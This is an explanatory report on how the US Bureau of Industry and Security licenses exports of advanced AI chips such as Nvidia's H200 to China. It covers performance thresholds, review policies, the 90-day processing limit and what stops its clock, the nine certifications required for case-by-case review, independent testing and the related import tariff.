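# US Export Licence Reviews for Advanced Chips: Processing Times, the US Supply Test and What the Data Show

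## How the United States licenses exports of advanced chips

Companies need a US government licence to send the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to certain countries, of which China is by far the largest market. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides on licence applications. BIS licenses dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, while the State Department licenses most weapons. AI chips count as dual-use because the same processors can run an online shop's recommendations or train a model for intelligence analysis or military planning.

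The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises BIS to keep a list of controlled items, prohibit unauthorised exports of them and require licences. BIS writes and amends the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are Parts 730 to 774 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, so a new chip rule can take effect on the day it is published. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed BIS's policy on Nvidia's H200 chip, was published and took effect on January 15, 2026.

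The EAR still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. They cover reexports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change its user or its use within one foreign country. They also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The chip controls would have little effect without this coverage of foreign-made chips, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's leading processors.

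### Which chips need a licence

BIS assigns each item on its control list a classification number. 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and components that contain them, so an exporter cannot avoid the control by shipping a finished server. Some products that contain these chips are classified under other numbers for other reasons, such as encryption, and are marked by a ".z" in the number. Within 3A090, paragraph "a" covers the most powerful processors, paragraph "b" a weaker tier, and paragraph "c" high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

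A processor's place depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and where a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

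1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, about 989.5 trillion per second, and the product is the same. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip zeros in its data, but the EAR exclude those higher speeds.

A processor falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its performance density, the EAR's term for the ratio of computing power to chip area, is high enough. This second test keeps designers from avoiding the control by dividing one large processor into several small ones that each have a TPP below 4,800.

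In January 2026 BIS added higher limits, under which processors bound for China can qualify for easier review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data move between a processor and its memory, and the H200's is about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The rule lists the H200 and a competing chip, AMD's MI325X, as examples of processors below both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which is over the limit.

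### Which destinations the controls cover

BIS groups countries by the concerns they raise. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau has its own entry in the EAR, so the chip rules name it alongside D:5.

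Exporters also need a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in D:5 or Macau. Supplying a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Malaysia therefore requires a licence, just as it would in Shanghai. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and restated it on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after exporters asked whether it was still in force.

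Exporters need a licence to send the weaker processors of 3A090.b to a longer list of destinations. As of June 2026, *Regional stability*, a section of the EAR in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a licence for exports to D:5 and also to groups D:1 and D:4, which contain countries that raise national security or missile proliferation concerns. It exempts countries that also belong to A:5 or A:6, two groups of US partners.

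### How BIS judges an application

A licence requirement means only that the exporter has to ask. The standard by which BIS then judges the request is the licence review policy, and the EAR use three main ones for chips:

- Under a **presumption of approval**, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse.
- Under **case-by-case review**, there is no default outcome, and reviewers judge each application on its own facts.
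- Under a **presumption of denial**, BIS refuses the licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it.

Suppose a US distributor applies to ship 1,000 H200s to a company that rents out computing power. The company has no known military ties and a sound security plan, but it opened only last year and reviewers know little about its owners' other businesses. Under a presumption of approval, reviewers would probably respond to this gap by adding a reporting condition rather than refusing the licence. Under case-by-case review, they would have to weigh the gap against the rest of the application and could decide either way. Under a presumption of denial, even a complete application might fail, because the distributor would have to show why this sale deserves an exception.

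The policy also affects how many companies apply. BIS expected its January 2026 change to bring in 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

The policy that applies depends on the chip, the route and the owner. The table shows several shipments under the rules as they stood after January 2026.

| Shipment | Review policy |
|---|---|
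| H200s from the United States to a company in China, with the required certifications | Case-by-case review |
| The same shipment without the certifications | Presumption of denial |
| H200s from a warehouse in Singapore to China | Presumption of denial |
| H200s from the United States to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| High-bandwidth memory to a plant in China whose owner has its headquarters outside D:5 and Macau | Presumption of approval |

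The certifications cover US supply, export volume, security and testing. Under this arrangement, a Chinese company has a better chance of a licence for H200s in China than for the same chips in its data centres abroad.

The Departments of State, Energy and Defense can review any licence application BIS receives and recommend a decision. The Defense Department has used the additional name Department of War since September 2025, though the EAR kept the older name. An application for 3A090.a chips has to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs reference website. The order can be conditional on the licence being granted, but companies cannot get a licence before they have a buyer. An executive order sets a 90-day limit for the whole process, though several exceptions pause the count.

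BIS can approve an application, approve it with conditions, deny it, or return it without action. Conditions may, for instance, limit who may use the chips or require reports on them. Returning an application without action closes the file with no judgement on the merits, typically because the application is incomplete or the shipment needs no licence. The exporter cannot ship until an approval arrives.

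### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS first controlled AI chips as a class in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and it required licences for more foreign-made products sent to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to whom exports need a special licence. The original 3A090 covered a chip only if it had both high computing power and fast connections to other chips. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the connection threshold as 600 gigabytes per second in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best processors with slower connections.

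In October 2023, BIS closed that route with a new rule. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and based 3A090 on TPP and performance density instead, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP of 2,368 put it just below the new thresholds, and its fast memory kept it useful for running trained AI models.

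In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued two more rules. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights (the learned numbers in a trained model) of the most advanced closed AI models. Most countries outside D:5 and the group of close allies each received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. BIS would presume approval for exports within the allocation and refuse any beyond it. The other rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), requires factories that make and package chips to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a unless certain facts about its designer or construction show otherwise.

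In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia directly, without amending 3A090, that the company needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia then waited months for the first licences. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the rule's text stayed in the EAR for another year and a half. In June 2026 the regulations therefore still contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS applied only in part. This mismatch prompted the questions that BIS answered in its guidance of May 31.

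In January 2026, BIS eased its licence review policy after mostly tightening controls until then. It replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips with case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and only for products already on sale in the United States. Exporters still needed a licence for every shipment that had needed one before.

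### What the rule of November 2026 changed

On November 19, 2026, BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately while BIS collects comments. According to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

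The rule addresses a gap that BIS created. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that the EAR do not apply to providing computing power over a network, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips in a third country even though selling it those chips would have required a licence.

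Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any destination if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 758 H200s) to companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. Morrison Foerster note that it also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

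The rule also adds a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as posing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". For these destinations, companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip belongs in 3A090.a. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and restores the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

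The November rule thus changes licence requirements a good deal, but it has a narrower effect on review policies. Repealing the AI Diffusion Rule should end the country allocations it created and the presumption of approval that went with them. The November rule's summary lists no change to the policy for H200-class chips that go from the United States to China, and case-by-case review appears to remain in place for them. The main consequence for BIS's licensing staff is more work, since sales to Singapore or Malaysia that needed no licence in October may need one now. BIS's processing times for 2025 and earlier years do not include these applications.

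## The 90-day limit and what stops the clock

President Bill Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (1995) set the time limit that still governs licence reviews, and BIS carries it out through section 750.4 of the EAR (BIS, *Part 750*). Both texts give the government 90 calendar days from registration to settle an application or pass it to the President. The 90 days include weekends and holidays but exclude the time an exporter spends answering questions and several other kinds of waiting. An application can therefore stay open far longer than three months without breaching the limit.

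### From registration to a decision

The 90-day count starts when BIS enters an application into its electronic licensing system, which may be later than the day the exporter submits it. If a defect prevents registration and BIS cannot reach the exporter to correct it, BIS sends the application back and the count never starts.

After registering an application, BIS has nine days for an initial review. It checks the item's classification, asks for missing information and returns the application if the shipment needs no licence. It can then decide the application alone or refer it to the other agencies at the same time. The US controls AI chips for reasons of regional stability, which the EAR list among the main concerns of both the Defense and State Departments.

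Each agency then has ten days to tell BIS what information is missing and 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. An agency that makes no recommendation within the 30 days is "deemed to have no objection to the final decision of BIS". BIS can still deny the licence, because the agency's silence does not count as a recommendation to approve.

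When the agencies disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, which has representatives from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The exporter can present information in person at an open session. The chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, then decides. The members do not normally vote, although the U.S. Code allows majority votes on a few technologies, including jet engine hot sections and "emerging or foundational technology".

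An agency that objects to the chair's decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a group of assistant secretaries that decides by majority vote. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, whose members are the cabinet secretaries, and the last goes to the President. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the agency must sign the later ones.

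| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review by BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations from the other agencies | 30 | 39 |
| Decision by the Operating Committee's chair | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal to the Advisory Committee | 5 | 58 |
| Decision by the Advisory Committee | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal to the Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| Decision by the Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

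The stages add up to 90 days, so the limit allows enough time for a dispute to reach the President, who has no deadline. Without a dispute, the agencies should finish by day 39. The rules don't assign the remaining 51 days to any step, so BIS can use them to issue the licence without missing the limit.

### What stops the clock

Section 750.4 and the executive order exclude several events from the count.

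| Event | Who starts it | Who determines how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| BIS asks a question or proposes licence conditions | BIS, with the exporter's agreement to the delay | The exporter |
| Another agency asks a question | The agency, through BIS | The exporter |
| Pre-licence check, which establishes who the buyer is and whether it is reliable | BIS or another agency | US officials, and the host government if it obstructs the check |
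| Request for a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the item | BIS, through the State Department | The foreign government |
| Consultation or review that an international arrangement requires | The US government | The other governments |
| Advance notice to Congress | The Commerce and State Departments | Fixed at 30 days for sensitive exports to Iran, North Korea and Syria |
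| Security plans for satellite launches | The exporter | The Defense Department and the National Security Agency |

The last two rows would not normally affect a sale of AI chips to China. The government's questions to the exporter matter more. The exporter decides how quickly to answer, but the executive order lets an agency ask for more information after reading the first answers, and it sets no maximum number of rounds. The exporter's agreement may also mean little in practice, because BIS returns an application without action if it cannot correct a serious deficiency in it.

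Returning an application also resets the count, because BIS treats a resubmission as a new application. If BIS returns an application on day 80, the exporter resubmits it at once, and BIS approves it 80 days later, the exporter has waited 160 days, but neither application has exceeded the 90-day limit.

Pre-licence checks stop the clock only if officials request them within five days of deciding that they are necessary and complete the analysis within another five. The EAR set no time limit on the check itself. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports 54 such checks in fiscal 2025, and BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025. That is fewer than two checks per thousand applications, so the checks can explain only a small share of long waits.

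If BIS intends to deny a licence, it must notify the exporter within five days of deciding and explain what changes, if any, might alter the decision. The exporter has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice unless BIS has told the exporter that it has changed its decision. BIS can stop the clock during this period to negotiate changes to the application.

Staff shortages and government shutdowns do not stop the clock. BIS blames a 43-day shutdown in late 2025 for slowing its reviews, but those days still count towards the limit. Days the agencies spend arguing with each other also count.

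### Two illustrative timelines

The dates and events below are invented to show how the count works.

In the simpler case, an exporter applies to send high-bandwidth memory to a plant in China owned by a company from an allied country. BIS registers the application on March 2, 2026, and refers it to the other agencies on March 9. All of them recommend approval by April 1, and BIS issues the licence on April 3. The review takes 32 days, all of which count toward the 90-day limit.

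In the other case, BIS registers an application the same day to export H200s to a company in China, and the Defense Department has doubts about the buyer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since registration | Days that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | BIS registers the application | 0 | 0 |
| March 10 | BIS refers it to the other agencies | 8 | 8 |
| March 18 | Defense asks who owns the buyer, and the clock stops | 16 | 16 |
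| April 22 | The exporter's answer arrives, and the clock restarts | 51 | 16 |
| May 4 | BIS requests a pre-licence check, and the clock stops | 63 | 28 |
| July 20 | BIS completes its analysis of the check, and the clock restarts | 140 | 28 |
| July 30 | State and Energy recommend approval, Defense recommends denial | 150 | 38 |
| August 12 | The Operating Committee's chair decides to approve | 163 | 51 |
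| August 17 | Defense appeals | 168 | 56 |
| August 27 | The Advisory Committee votes to approve with conditions | 178 | 66 |
| September 1 | The time for appeal ends, BIS sends the conditions to the exporter, and the clock stops | 183 | 71 |
| September 15 | The exporter accepts the conditions, and the clock restarts | 197 | 71 |
| September 17 | BIS issues the licence | 199 | 73 |

The exporter waits 199 days, but 126 of them do not count towards the 90-day limit. Of the 73 that do, 40 are for ordinary review and 33 are for the dispute between the agencies, so BIS meets the limit with 17 days to spare.

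Suppose BIS's leadership leaves the licence unsigned after September 15 while it reconsiders its China policy. No rule stops the clock for that reason, so the 90th day falls on October 4. If BIS issues the licence on December 15, the count is 162 days.

### Excluded time, disagreement and holds

An exporter may describe all of this waiting as delay, but it has three different causes.

The procedure allows some time to be excluded from the 90-day limit. A long exclusion may mean that reviewers are examining a difficult buyer carefully, or that the exporter is slow to answer. It can also hide slow work by the government, because an official's question stops the clock even if it is asked late in the review.

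Time spent on **disagreement between agencies** counts towards the 90 days. Such disagreement was once uncommon. In fiscal 2023, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, about one for every 60 of the 37,943 applications BIS processed, and 45 of them went on to the Advisory Committee, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. After BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, more disputes reached the Operating Committee than it could manage. It was not designed for so many, according to Eileen Albanese, a BIS office director, in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024). BIS now describes the chair's deadline more loosely than the EAR do, saying on its web page *Operating Committee (OC)* that the decision comes "on average within 14 days".

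*Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS did not give the other agencies ready access to all the relevant information. Officials at those agencies told GAO that they had at times recommended denial only to start the dispute process, in which everyone receives more information (quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says*, 2025). Better access to files might shorten these reviews without changing anyone's view of the exports.

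**A hold with no basis in the rules** occurs when BIS does not act on an application even though the review is over or could proceed. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that several exporters it surveyed suspected this. They described applications, mainly for China, that appear to wait at the final approval stage for guidance from BIS's leadership. A hold can fit within the 90-day limit, which leaves some days unassigned after the agencies finish, but BIS misses its own deadline once the count passes 90.

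An exporter often cannot tell which of these is happening, so a survey of exporters has the same limitation. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, a trade group. Two thirds had licence applications pending for at least three months, which Zheng treats as a breach of the 90-day requirement. Many of these delays may be breaches, but in the contested timeline above, more than three months pass while only 28 days count towards the limit. Waits of one to two years, which 31 percent of the companies reported, are harder to explain by excluded time alone.

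### The 30-day target in ECRA

The 90-day limit does not come from statute, although BIS calls it a "statutory benchmark" in its report for fiscal 2025. The statute, ECRA, requires BIS to make licensing decisions "in an expeditious manner" and to keep applicants informed of their status, but it sets no binding number of days.

In ECRA's licensing section, Congress asks the Secretary of Commerce to "make best efforts" to process applications generally within 30 days of the request. This is the section's only number, and it appears in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that creates no legal duty. BIS's 2025 average of 62 days was within the regulation's 90-day limit but about twice Congress's target.

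Another sense of Congress in ECRA is that export licensing "should be consistent with" the procedures in Executive Order 12981. This wording does not make the order law, although CSIS describes the order as codified by ECRA. A president could change the 90-day limit with a new executive order, and BIS could then amend section 750.4 without first asking for public comment.

### What happens after day 90

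The executive order, section 750.4 and ECRA do not provide for automatic approval of an application that runs past the 90-day limit. Under the rules, an application reaches the President only if the head of an agency that lost at the Review Board appeals, so one that BIS has merely left unsigned cannot reach the President.

The exporter has no clear remedy either. BIS's *Part 756* lets a company appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, but the appeal must concern an "administrative action taken by BIS" and arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice. A company still waiting for a decision has no such notice. Even if BIS accepted its appeal, the Under Secretary would only have to decide it "within a reasonable time".

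Exporters also have little recourse in court when a review runs late. The last section of the executive order rules out any right that a company could enforce against the government. When a federal agency takes too long, people usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but ECRA exempts BIS's licensing from that law's provisions on court review. Exporters could still sue on other grounds, such as the Constitution, but ECRA contains no fixed deadline they could cite. ECRA's main predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had a similar exemption. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and technology, that exemption for years made the Commerce Department's actions nearly impossible to challenge effectively in court.

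But the 1979 law gave exporters a remedy for missed deadlines. According to the 2000 edition of the U.S. Code, an exporter could petition the Secretary of Commerce and, if the department did not correct the problem within 20 days, ask a federal court to enforce the timetable. A licence for certain exports to allied countries also took effect automatically after 15 working days unless the department denied it or told the exporter that it needed more time.

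Daedalus Enterprises, a maker of remote-sensing equipment, used the court remedy over a delayed application to export an airborne scanner to Romania. The law then allowed up to 240 days for applications that needed review by allied governments, but Daedalus still had no decision some 29 months after filing. The government argued that the delay was understandable because the application raised national security questions at several levels of review. In *Daedalus Enterprises, Inc. v. Baldrige*, Judge Barrington Parker (1983) rejected that argument because Congress had set a detailed schedule. He ruled for the company, which was entitled to a timely decision but not to a licence.

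When Congress passed ECRA in 2018, it repealed most of the 1979 law and left out the court remedy and automatic approval. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed by Representative Gregory Meeks (2026), would restore neither. It would add to ECRA that BIS "should" decide within 90 days of submission. After 120 days without a decision, BIS would have to tell the applicant why. BIS would also have to report to Congress every quarter how many applications were on hold, how many had a licensing officer's signature, and why any had been pending for 90 days or more. Those figures would help Congress tell long reviews from applications that nobody is reviewing.

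## What case-by-case review asks of an applicant

To get case-by-case review for H200-class chips, an exporter has to supply evidence about the chips, the buyer and often the buyer's own customers. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out nine requirements in a new paragraph of the EAR, (dd)(1)(i) to (ix). An application without these certifications, or a promise to provide them before export, stays under the presumption of denial.

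### Which sales qualify

Besides the TPP limit of 21,000, a chip has to stay below 6,500 gigabytes per second of "total DRAM bandwidth". DRAM is a processor's working memory, and the figure adds up the bandwidth of all of it, inside or outside the processor's package. Memory that the processor reaches through its connections to other devices can count towards a separate figure, interconnect bandwidth, but a designer must count it in at least one of the two.

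Only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify for case-by-case review, not reexports. BIS did not explain why it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client note *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026).

BIS's summary of the rule adds that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The amended regulations only require the exporter to report how many units have gone to US customers and do not contain that date, so it is unclear how BIS would treat a chip that meets both technical limits but goes on sale later.

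### The nine certifications

The exporter makes all nine certifications but may have little of the evidence for them. Gibson Dunn point out that only the manufacturer is likely to know a chip's total US sales, and only the buyer may know who will rent computing time on it. Nvidia can answer the questions about its chips from its own records, but a company that builds servers with those chips would have to ask Nvidia for figures covering every other distributor.

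| Paragraph | What the exporter certifies or supplies | Who holds the evidence | Who can check it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | US sales of the chip and its specifications | Manufacturer | BIS, and the testing lab for most specifications | With the application |
| (ii) and (iii) | US supply and the 50 percent cap | Manufacturer | BIS | Before approval, though the supply promise also covers later shipments |
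| (iv) | No military, weapons or blacklisted users | Buyer, and the exporter's own research | BIS and the other agencies | Before approval, with a promise about later remote access |
| (v) | The buyer's customer screening | Buyer | Reviewers on paper, officials on a visit | Normally before approval |
| (vi) | List of remote users | Buyer and its resellers | BIS and the other agencies | Normally before approval |
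| (vii) | Limits on sharing trained models | Buyer and its cloud customers | Hard for any outsider to check | Promise before approval, conduct after export |
| (viii) | Physical security | Buyer | Reviewers on paper, officials on a visit | Normally before approval |
| (ix) | Independent testing | Testing lab | BIS, from the lab's certificate | Promise before approval, test before each shipment |

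The timing is more flexible than the table suggests, because BIS accepts a commitment to submit the certification later, provided it arrives before the chips leave the country. BIS could therefore approve a licence before it has all the documents. Reviewers can still ask for a customer list before deciding, which pauses the 90-day clock until the exporter answers. BIS also reserves the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate".

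The exporter reports US sales and five of the chip's specifications: total processing performance (TPP), total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory packaged with the processor, and peak power use. It must explain any change since the product's launch. A standard H200 should need little explanation. Gibson Dunn expect more difficulty with chips customised for one buyer, because the exporter has to account for each difference from the base model.

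Under paragraph (iv), the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses. No one on the Entity List or under certain Treasury sanctions may be a party to the sale or use the chips remotely. A signed assurance from the buyer may not be enough. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) warns that "knowledge" of a violation under the EAR includes awareness that one is highly probable, so exporters have to follow up on signs that an assurance is false.

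US agencies can also disagree about who counts as a military user. The Defense Department has identified Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as having ties to the Chinese military, yet BIS approved chip sales to all four (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, Associated Press). The January rule refers to the EAR's definitions of a military end user and does not mention the Defense Department's findings.

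The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's "Know Your Customer" procedures, the checks it uses to establish who its customers are. The exporter must also describe the physical security of the site. In its introduction to the rule, BIS calls for "rigorous" screening, but the regulation sets no minimum standard for screening or site security. Reviewers have to decide for themselves whether, for example, the buyer need only check a customer's business registration or should also trace its owners.

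If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. It must also list users elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. For a Chinese cloud company, that could mean listing nearly every customer. A company that sells through brokers may not know all of its customers, and Chinese law may prevent it from handing over their names, according to Gibson Dunn.

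**Trained models.** A buyer that rents out computing power must agree not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS authorises the transfer. It must also agree not to give the prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. The first promise seems to conflict with publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as several Chinese companies do. Both promises concern conduct after export, so reviewers can judge only whether the buyer is likely to keep them.

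These remote-access conditions went further than the general rules of the time. In January 2026 BIS still held that the EAR did not cover computing power supplied over a network, but it could set conditions on such access when it approved a chip sale. Gibson Dunn questioned whether BIS had clear authority to regulate services that foreign companies provide. Morgan Lewis thought the conditions might mean that BIS was reconsidering its position, and in November BIS extended its controls to remote access.

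### Independent testing

Paragraph (ix) requires an outside laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The lab can test a representative sample from a batch, rather than every chip, to confirm that computing power, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than stated in the application. The exporter then sends the lab's certificate to BIS.

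The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and run the tests there. No company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country may control it, and it may not have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the transaction. BIS can withdraw a lab's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use the lab then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS that they have found a qualified replacement.

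Testing addresses a narrow risk, that an exporter ships a more powerful chip than the one the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved. The BIS press release for the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the tests as verifying a product's "performance and security", but the regulation specifies only performance measures. A lab in the United States also cannot establish who will use the chips in China.

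The tests take place after approval, so they lengthen the buyer's wait but not BIS's processing time, which ends with the decision. Morgan Lewis advises exporters to allow extra time for the tests and perhaps to run trial sessions with a lab in advance.

### The tariff on chips that enter for testing

Factories outside the United States make most of the chips the policy covers. Since the policy applies only to exports from the United States, those chips have to enter the country before they can go to China. The presidential proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips starting January 15, 2026, the day the export rule took effect.

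The proclamation exempts chips for use in US data centres, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, industry and the public sector. None of these categories obviously fits a chip that enters the US only to be tested before going to China. The law firm Covington (2026) concludes that the importer would presumably have to pay the tariff. The tariff on a shipment with a customs value of $20 million is $5 million.

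Importers can often reclaim duty when they re-export goods, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules that out for this tariff. Companies can also normally hold foreign goods in a foreign trade zone, a designated site in the United States, without paying duty until the goods leave the zone for the US market. That does not help here because the export rule requires the lab to test the chips inside US customs territory, and these zones count as outside it for most duty purposes.

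The tariff applies to fewer chips than the export policy does. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, the customs agency gives two narrow ranges:

| | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| First range | More than 14,000 and less than 17,500 | More than 4,500 and less than 5,000 |
| Second range | More than 20,800 and less than 21,100 | More than 5,800 and less than 6,200 |

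Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s), falls in the first range. AMD's MI325X falls in the second. The main version of Nvidia's older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but a memory bandwidth of only about 3,350 GB/s, so it can qualify for case-by-case review without incurring the tariff.

The tariff may have a purpose besides protecting US industry. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. ECRA forbids BIS from charging a fee for a licence application. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect the money without breaking that ban. The two amounts may differ, because the tariff is based on a chip's value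 at import and the announced share is based on sales revenue.

The arrangement also affects companies that do no business in China. A US manufacturer that imports these chips, builds them into servers and sells the servers abroad must pay the tariff too. Gibson Dunn warns that this could discourage such manufacturing in the United States.

An exporter has good reason to wait for its licence before importing chips bound for China, because it cannot recover the tariff if BIS refuses. If it waits, importing and testing happen after approval. The tariff raises the cost of the sale but does not add to what BIS has to review.

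### BIS's estimate of the extra work

BIS estimated that the 100 extra applications it expected each year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork. That comes to about 17 minutes per application:

28.3 hours × 60 ÷ 100 applications ≈ 17 minutes

In the same notice, BIS says its standard application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. A hundred extra forms would take 49.5 hours, so the estimate is too low even for the forms alone. BIS also expected a "minimal" increase in a separate category of paperwork for reporting the lab results.

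An exporter could hardly collect a cloud company's customer list in seventeen minutes, let alone check it. The exporter also has to obtain sales figures from the manufacturer and descriptions of the buyer's screening and security. Gibson Dunn expected the burden to be so heavy that "only a small handful of companies" could use the policy.

The figure comes from an analysis under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers the time the public spends supplying information to the government. It excludes the time officials at BIS and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy spend reading and discussing that information. The rule does not estimate the officials' time, which is what would affect processing times.

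### Why a more permissive policy might take longer

A policy that makes approval more likely could still lengthen reviews. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A presumption of denial requires little fact-finding, because reviewers can refuse unless the exporter shows a strong reason to approve.
2. Case-by-case review requires much more, because reviewers have to weigh the facts before they can decide either way.
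3. Each additional fact is something that the agencies can question or dispute.

The certifications support the claim that weighing the facts takes more work. A BIS spokesperson told Huamani and Rugaber that the rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Officials must use judgement to assess several of those requirements, such as whether a buyer's screening is good enough, and when in doubt they can no longer refuse by default.

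A simple calculation shows how the number of facts can add to delay. Suppose that each of the nine certifications has a 10 percent chance of prompting a question to the exporter, and that the chances are independent. The probability of at least one question is then

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61

or 61 percent. The 10 percent is an invented figure, and the chances are unlikely to be independent, since a doubtful buyer may raise several questions at once. But an application with nine points to check is much more likely to need another round of questions than an application with one.

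The claim that denial requires little work is weaker. Agencies have to justify a recommendation to deny, and the exporter can contest BIS's decision before it becomes final. An exporter that applies despite a presumption of denial probably believes it has a strong case, which agencies have to examine and can disagree about.

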